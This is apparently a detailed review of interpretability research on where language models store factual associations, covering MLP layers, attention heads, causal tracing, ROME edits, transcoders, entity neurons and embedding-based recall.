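Fact Finding reports that it mostly failed at the ambitious version of its goal. It recommends treating the early MLP layers as a black box that produces multi-token embeddings, and studying what the embeddings contain and how later layers use them. In a later comment, Nanda called the results fairly negative but still thought the circuit analysis was good, and suggested other approaches such as transcoders. Lawrence Chan, an alignment researcher, agreed in his response that there might be no interpretable features to recover. He thought small artificial models of memorisation were the better way to study the problem, and was most hopeful about uses of interpretability that don't require understanding factual recall.

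### What later methods found

A transcoder is a network that imitates an MLP layer using a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers hope these features are easier to interpret than neurons. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) applied a transcoder spanning several layers to almost the same prompt, "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", in an 18-layer model that gave "basketball" a probability of 65%.

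They found two main paths, one from "plays" and "sport" to features that promote sports in general, and one from Michael Jordan's name to features related to basketball. Suppressing the starting features of either path changed the answer a lot but had much less effect on the other path. This fits the additive account of Chughtai and colleagues.

The lookup at "Jordan" remained messy. One feature in layer 1 already recognised the full name, and *Fact Finding* had not isolated such a feature. Others responded to "Michael", to other celebrities or to apparently unrelated things, including one that was more active on the word "synergy" than on Michael Jordan. The researchers grouped them all by hand, so their diagram shows much of the lookup as a single box. A transcoder can also reproduce an MLP's output by a different mechanism from the original, and Ameisen and colleagues found that its predictions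 about interventions got much worse over many layers.

The researchers also studied addition, where a feature for "the sum is 5" can't respond to both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 in one step without also responding to 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. A linear rule fails on Michael Duncan for the same reason. For addition, however, they did find readable intermediate features, such as one for numbers ending in 6 and 9. This difference is what we would expect from the memorisation argument, because addition has regularities for such features to capture and athletes' names have very few.

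Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026), in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, are more optimistic about single neurons. They used 200 popular entities to search seven models for "entity cells", neurons that respond strongly and consistently to one person or place. In Qwen2.5-7B, 99% of the best candidates were in layers 0 to 5. Multiplying the Obama cell's activation by −3 cut a normalised recall score for Obama from 1.0 to 0.123, while the score for Trump stayed at 0.996. Of the 200 cells, 131 passed this kind of test.

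They also replaced the name with "X", gave that position an average entity vector and activated a single cell. On 109 questions that the model could answer with the real name present, its top five predictions included a correct answer 63.3% of the time, compared with 1.8% when they activated another entity's cell. This is better evidence than the suppression test, in which a factor of −3 reverses the neuron's normal effect rather than just switching it off. But they tuned the activation strength for each entity, and the causal evidence was weaker in the other six models.

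These cells challenge the view that the lookup can't be traced to particular neurons, at least for famous names in one model. But they seem to supply only the subject's identity, and the model still has to get from there to a spouse or a birthplace. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, suggest that this takes several steps. They passed the subject's vector through only some of the layers of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, filling the skipped layers with activations from another subject, and looked for sets of layers that produced the answer but failed if any layer was removed. Most facts needed more than one layer, often not adjacent, and most had at least one alternative set that also worked. The model may not use these alternatives when it runs without intervention, but the need for several layers agrees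 with the results in Pythia.

### Building a fact store instead

In *Stuffing MLPs Full of Facts* (November 2025), Dugan, Garcia and colleagues at Stanford worked out weights that make an MLP store a chosen list of facts, instead of dissecting a trained MLP. Their design compresses each subject vector into a short code, then expands the code into the answer vector. Storing *F* facts this way takes a number of parameters proportional to *F* log *F*, if the answer vectors are well spread out. No design can scale better, because with *V* possible answers there are *V* to the power *F* possible lists, and picking out one of them takes *F* log *V* bits. *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers* (2025) gives the proof and shows that the number of parameters needed rises when the answer vectors are crowded together.

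Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MLPs are Hebbians*, found a simpler construction with the same scaling. It extends the outer-product memory of keys *k* and values *v* that Kowshik and Feucht describe:

$$\text{MLP}(x) = \sum_i v_i \, \langle \phi(k_i), \phi(x) \rangle, \qquad \phi(x) = (Ax) \odot (Gx)$$

Here *A* and *G* are random matrices, ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry, and the angle brackets measure how much two vectors overlap. This roughly squares the overlap between keys, so two names that share a token and overlap by 0.5 would interfere with a strength of only 0.25. This is close to pure hash-and-lookup, with random weights that scramble the name and a second matrix that holds the facts.

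This doesn't show that Pythia works this way. Even the best version of the construction needs about 6 to 10 times as many parameters as an MLP trained by gradient descent to store the same facts, so training finds a more efficient solution. Garcia and colleagues also prove that, under a technical condition, any MLP is exactly equivalent to a memory of this general type. But because the result applies to every MLP, it can't be used to identify what distinguishes those that store facts.

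The constructed MLPs work inside small transformers. In a one-layer model of books and their authors, Dugan and colleagues changed 10% of the facts by swapping in a new MLP that they had trained separately. The edits scored 0.999 on a combined measure of editing success, compared with 0.550 for the best existing method. In the earlier experiments, though, the researchers had to remove the residual connections and fix some of the attention weights, partly to stop the transformer from storing the facts in its attention layers instead, which an ordinary language model can do.

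## Are facts stored in the MLP layers?

Constructed MLPs can't show where ordinary language models store facts, so the evidence has to come from trained models. Much of the evidence for MLP layers comes from editing them. If rewriting an MLP matrix changes the model's answer about the Space Needle, that suggests the matrix held the old answer. Garcia and colleagues count such edits, along with attempts at reverse-engineering like *Fact Finding*, as strong evidence that MLP layers store facts.

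### Why a successful edit doesn't locate a fact

Meng and colleagues had compared tracing with editing only after averaging over many facts, so Hase and colleagues compared them for each fact separately. If editing works by overwriting a stored fact, then a fact whose tracing effect is largest at layer 17 should be easier to edit there than at layer 5.

They took 652 CounterFact facts that GPT-J knew. For each fact, they measured the tracing effect of the MLP layers, restoring five at a time, and then used ROME to insert a false answer at one of nine layers between 1 and 28. Their main measure of success was the rewrite score,

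$$\frac{p_{\text{after}} - p_{\text{before}}}{1 - p_{\text{before}}}$$

where *p* is the probability of the false answer. An edit that raises it from 0.02 to 0.90 scores 0.88 / 0.98, or about 0.90.

For many facts, the tracing effect peaked outside layers 4 to 9, where ROME and its successor MEMIT normally edit GPT-J, but this made no difference to the edits. ROME's rewrite score averaged 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer tested except the last. At layer 6, facts with larger tracing effects were slightly harder to edit (correlation −0.13), and at most other layers the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in the rewrite score, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%.

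Scores so close to 100% leave little variation for tracing to predict. But the result was similar for reworded prompts, where the choice of layer explained 27.9% of the variance and tracing added 2.4 percentage points. Hase and colleagues also tried three other editing methods and several other tasks, such as erasing a fact or forcing the right answer despite noise on the subject. Tracing never added more than 3.2 points to the explained variance in the rewrite score. Restricting the analysis to the 74 facts with the most concentrated tracing effects didn't improve the predictions either.

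The arithmetic of a rank-one edit shows how this can happen. Leaving out a correction that protects other subjects, ROME adds an outer product to the MLP's second matrix *M*. If the subject's key *k* has length one, then

$$(M + a k^T)\,k = Mk + a$$

The edit can therefore add any vector *a* to the layer's output for this subject, whatever *M* contained before. It succeeds if the later layers turn that addition into the new answer. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) shows that for any patch along a single direction of an MLP layer's neuron activations, there is a rank-one weight edit that changes the layer's output at that token in the same way, so a successful edit may amount to a permanent patch.

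Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit at one layer can override what five or ten other layers contribute. They write, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." They find this surprising because reordering a transformer's layers usually does great damage. Their result means that ROME's success doesn't confirm that MLP layers store facts, but it isn't evidence against that claim either. The old fact may well have been in MLP weights, though not necessarily the ones ROME changed.

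### Do attention heads store facts too?

Geva and colleagues looked for facts directly in the attention weights. If a head with matrix *W* (its value-output matrix) read the raw embedding of token *t*, it would promote token *u* by

$$e_u^T\, W\, e_t$$

where *e* is a token's embedding. For every extraction event, they asked whether some head ranked the answer among the ten most promoted tokens for any of the subject's tokens. For Beats Music, this would mean finding "Apple" near the top of a head's list for "Beats" or "Music".

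They found such a head in 30.2% of extraction events in GPT-2 XL and 39.3% in GPT-J. In GPT-2 XL, the mappings were spread over 150 heads, mostly in layers 24 to 45, and the most frequent heads each encoded hundreds of mappings. Geva and colleagues concluded that attention weights encode factual associations as well.

Alternatively, the head may translate the fact, converting an "Apple" already present in the vector it receives into a form that the output stage can use. If the head stored the fact, it would receive only the identity of Beats Music and supply "Apple" from its own weights. The test seems to favour storage in the head, because a raw embedding has not been through any MLP layer. But embeddings already contain some of a subject's attributes, so the head might only be reading those.

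A head in layer 30 also receives a vector that 29 layers have changed, not a raw embedding, and the researchers acknowledge that this makes their method only an approximation. The difference mattered in their patching experiment, where extraction was far more frequent with vectors from after the first layer than with raw embeddings.

A head's matrix is linear, which also limits what the head can store. It could store a link from "Eiffel" to "Paris", because that one token is enough to determine the answer. It can't recognise Michael Jordan from "Michael" and "Jordan" unless earlier layers have already combined them, for the same reason that a linear rule fails on Michael Duncan. In the *Fact Finding* study, L16H20 looks like a translator, because a probe with one direction per sport could replace it without any information about individual players. Attention heads probably do store some associations,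 but the 30% and 39% figures don't measure the share of facts they store.

### The Qwen exception

The strongest claim for attention concerns the Qwen models. Choe and colleagues tested their 17 models on 100 correctly completed facts, using three interventions that earlier studies had applied to GPT-2 XL. At the last subject token, they restored clean outputs (restoration), held one component's outputs at their noisy values (severing), or zeroed the outputs of five consecutive layers and measured a version of the attributes rate (knockout).

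Restoration and knockout both pointed to early attention in Qwen2.5-1.5B, but severing did not. The table shows how much the restoration effect dropped when the researchers severed the layer where each component's effect was most concentrated.

| Model | Attention severed | MLP severed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 31.3% | 69.5% |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 10.8% | 89.4% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 8.3% | 83.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | −0.1% | 83.6% |

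Qwen's results on this test look much like LLaMA's. Choe and colleagues trust the knockout result more, arguing that information can bypass one severed attention layer. That is plausible, but zeroing five layers can corrupt the subject vector without removing any stored fact.

Both results would make sense if early attention gathers the parts of the name and the MLP layers then retrieve the facts. Restoring attention would repair the input to the MLP layers, but the answer would still depend on them. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* reports a similar split between attention and MLP layers. Restoring the attention output of layer 0 alone gave a recovery score of 0.238, restoring MLP layers 1 to 8 alone gave 0.781, and restoring both gave 0.943.

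One of Choe and colleagues' checks counts against this explanation. They repeated the restoration test with single-token subjects, where attention has no earlier parts of the name to gather, and the Qwen pattern remained. Early attention in Qwen must therefore do something else that recall needs, which could include supplying facts.

The DeepSeek model in the table is a Qwen model that DeepSeek trained further on the outputs of its R1 model, so it is not independent support for the exception. The version based on LLaMA kept LLaMA's reliance on MLP layers. Results also varied within families, as knockout pointed to early attention in LLaMA-3.2-3B and gave inconsistent results in the 7B Qwen model distilled from R1. The researchers compared MLP width, number of heads, type of attention and vocabulary size, but none of these explained which models relied on attention.

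### Supplying the missing MLP outputs

A different kind of test uses vision-language models, many of which consist of an image encoder attached to an existing text model, the backbone. *Too Late to Recall* (Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues, 2025) asked 14 such models 1,000 factual questions each about things in pictures, using only pictures whose subject the model had identified correctly. Eleven did worse than their backbones did when given the subject's name as text. LLaVA-MORE-8B, for example, answered 23% correctly, compared with 41% for its backbone.

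The researchers suspected that these models recognise the subject only after the early MLP layers that would have retrieved the facts. In three LLaVA models, linear probes could identify the pictured object reliably only from the middle-to-late layers. In Gemma-3-12B, which lost no accuracy with pictures, the probes worked from the first layers.

For each LLaVA vision-language model, they then collected 100 questions that the model got wrong and its backbone got right. They recorded the outputs of the backbone's early MLP layers as it read the subject's name, and copied them into the LLaVA model. This corrected 35% of the answers on average. Copying the same outputs to random positions corrected 16%, and moving the LLaVA model's own vectors from later layers back into earlier ones corrected 13%.

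Part of the advantage over random positions may come from how they chose the position, since they used gradients to find the one most likely to push the model towards the backbone's answer. They also didn't try attention outputs for comparison. Still, the experiment bears on whether the middle MLP layers retrieve facts or only assemble the name, which causal tracing left open. The LLaVA models could already name the subject, so they were missing something other than its identity, and early MLP outputs supplied some of it.

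Asking the models to reason in words before answering, which lets them write out the name, often helped too. It raised Pixtral-12B from 36% to 48%, slightly above its backbone's 45% under the same prompting. But LLaVA-1.5-7B got slightly worse, which the researchers attributed to less structured answers.

### Backups and repairs

Removing a component may do little damage even if the model normally relies on it. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) tested this on CounterFact prompts in a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They measured how much each layer adds directly to the answer's logit, and how far the logit fell when they replaced the layer's output with its output on another prompt. The logit should fall by at least the layer's direct contribution, but for most layers and prompts it fell by less.

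This happened because later layers compensated. When the researchers removed attention layer 18 in one example, attention layer 20 contributed more than usual, and late MLP layers, which normally lower the top answer's logit, lowered it less. If layer 18 normally added 3 to the logit and the other layers made up 2 after its removal, the logit would fall by only 1. The researchers measured this at the final token, but similar compensation at the subject could help explain why severing attention in Qwen had so little effect.

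Hochman and colleagues searched for redundancy at the subject, using 2,000 CounterFact prompts each for Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. For a prompt like "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", they first found the earliest layer at which they could freeze the subject's vector and still get "German". On average this was around layer 5 of 32 in Llama and layer 8 of 36 in Qwen.

They then built a path to that layer in jumps, filling the skipped layers with activations from a prompt about Bill Gates. Starting from the embeddings, they made each jump as long as they could while the model still answered "German".

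| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Average path length, counting the embedding | 5.91 | 7.97 |
| Paths that skip at least one layer | 33.1% | 78.6% |
| Prompts with an alternative path | 80.1% | 82.7% |
| Average length of alternative paths | 9.47 | 10.47 |

Hochman and colleagues found the alternative paths by letting the search run past the original endpoint. These paths ended much later, around layer 14 in Llama and layer 18 in Qwen. They conclude that facts are spread over the parameters of several layers, and that the usual view, which places facts in specific MLP layers, is misleading.

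The evidence for this is uneven. Two thirds of the Llama paths are unbroken runs of early layers, much like MLP layers 2 to 6 in Pythia. The method patches whole layers, so it can't separate the effects of attention from those of the MLP. A layer can also be necessary without storing anything, for instance if it assembles the name or converts the result into a usable form. The alternative paths may not be used in a normal run.

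They offer an explanation for the mismatch between tracing and editing. If recall takes several necessary steps, an edit can succeed by interfering with any of them, even in a layer that doesn't store the fact. This explains successful edits in early layers, but it fits ROME's success at layers 21 and 25 of GPT-J less well if GPT-J finishes processing the subject as early as Llama does. A better explanation for those layers seems to be that the edit overrides the earlier result.

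Enrichment may not simply accumulate facts either. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) measured the direction of each layer's contribution to the residual stream over about 100,000 tokens. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Qwen2, each layer tended to undo part of what the previous one had added, and the average cosine similarity between successive contributions was about −0.2. An attribute in one layer's output may therefore be partly gone a layer later. They didn't study factual recall specifically, and they found no such pattern in GPT-2, the family in which Meng and colleagues developed the view that MLP layers store facts.

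### Facts in the embeddings

The MLP layers might also take part in recall without containing the facts. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) proves that a one-layer transformer can work this way. The proof considers *N* subjects and *R* relations, with an arbitrary answer for each pair. Each subject's embedding contains a short code for each of its *R* answers, and the MLP passes on only the code for the relation in the question.

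A simple gate can do the selecting. Let *b* be one bit of the stored code for the owner of Beats Music, and let *q* be 1 if the question asks about ownership and 0 otherwise. Then

$$\max(0,\; b + q - 1)$$

equals *b* when the question is about ownership and 0 when it isn't. The same gate works for every subject, so the MLP needs to know nothing about Beats Music. Its width grows only with *R* log *N*, whereas an MLP that looks up each pair separately needs a width proportional to *N* × *R*. The facts still take up about as many parameters in total, but they are in the embedding table.

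Small trained models learned the same kind of solution. Ravfogel and colleagues trained one-layer transformers on random facts about 4,096 subjects, with up to 16 relations. When the embeddings were trained, 128 dimensions were enough to learn all the facts, and a linear map could read each answer from the subject's embedding almost perfectly. When the embeddings were frozen at random values, the largest task needed 512 dimensions. The frozen embeddings contained no facts, so the model had to store the facts in its other weights.

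They then froze a trained model's MLP, invented a new set of facts, and calculated subject embeddings that encoded them in the same format. Without further training, the model answered many questions about the new facts, which it could not have done if its MLP had memorised the old ones.

As expected, when the models had too few dimensions to hold everything, 78 to 84% of their errors were correct answers to a different question about the same subject. At a similar level of accuracy, the share was 39% with frozen embeddings and 84% without.

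For pretrained language models, the evidence is only correlational. Ravfogel and colleagues took facts from Wikipedia that the models could recall and trained linear probes to predict the answer from the vector at the last subject token. In three Llama and Qwen models, the best probes were about three quarters of the way through the network and were right 53 to 55% of the time, compared with 14 to 18% for always guessing the most common answer. This shows that a linear probe can often read the answer from the vector, but not that the model selects among answers as the small models do.

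The small models also gave every subject its own token. In a real model, the embedding of "Michael" can't hold the facts about every Michael, so the model has to build a vector for Michael Jordan first. Ravfogel and colleagues expect the structure to appear in intermediate layers for such names. The early MLP layers would then replace the embedding table, as in the multi-token embeddings of *Fact Finding*, and later layers would select the relevant fact. If so, many of the facts about subjects with multi-token names would still be stored in MLP weights.
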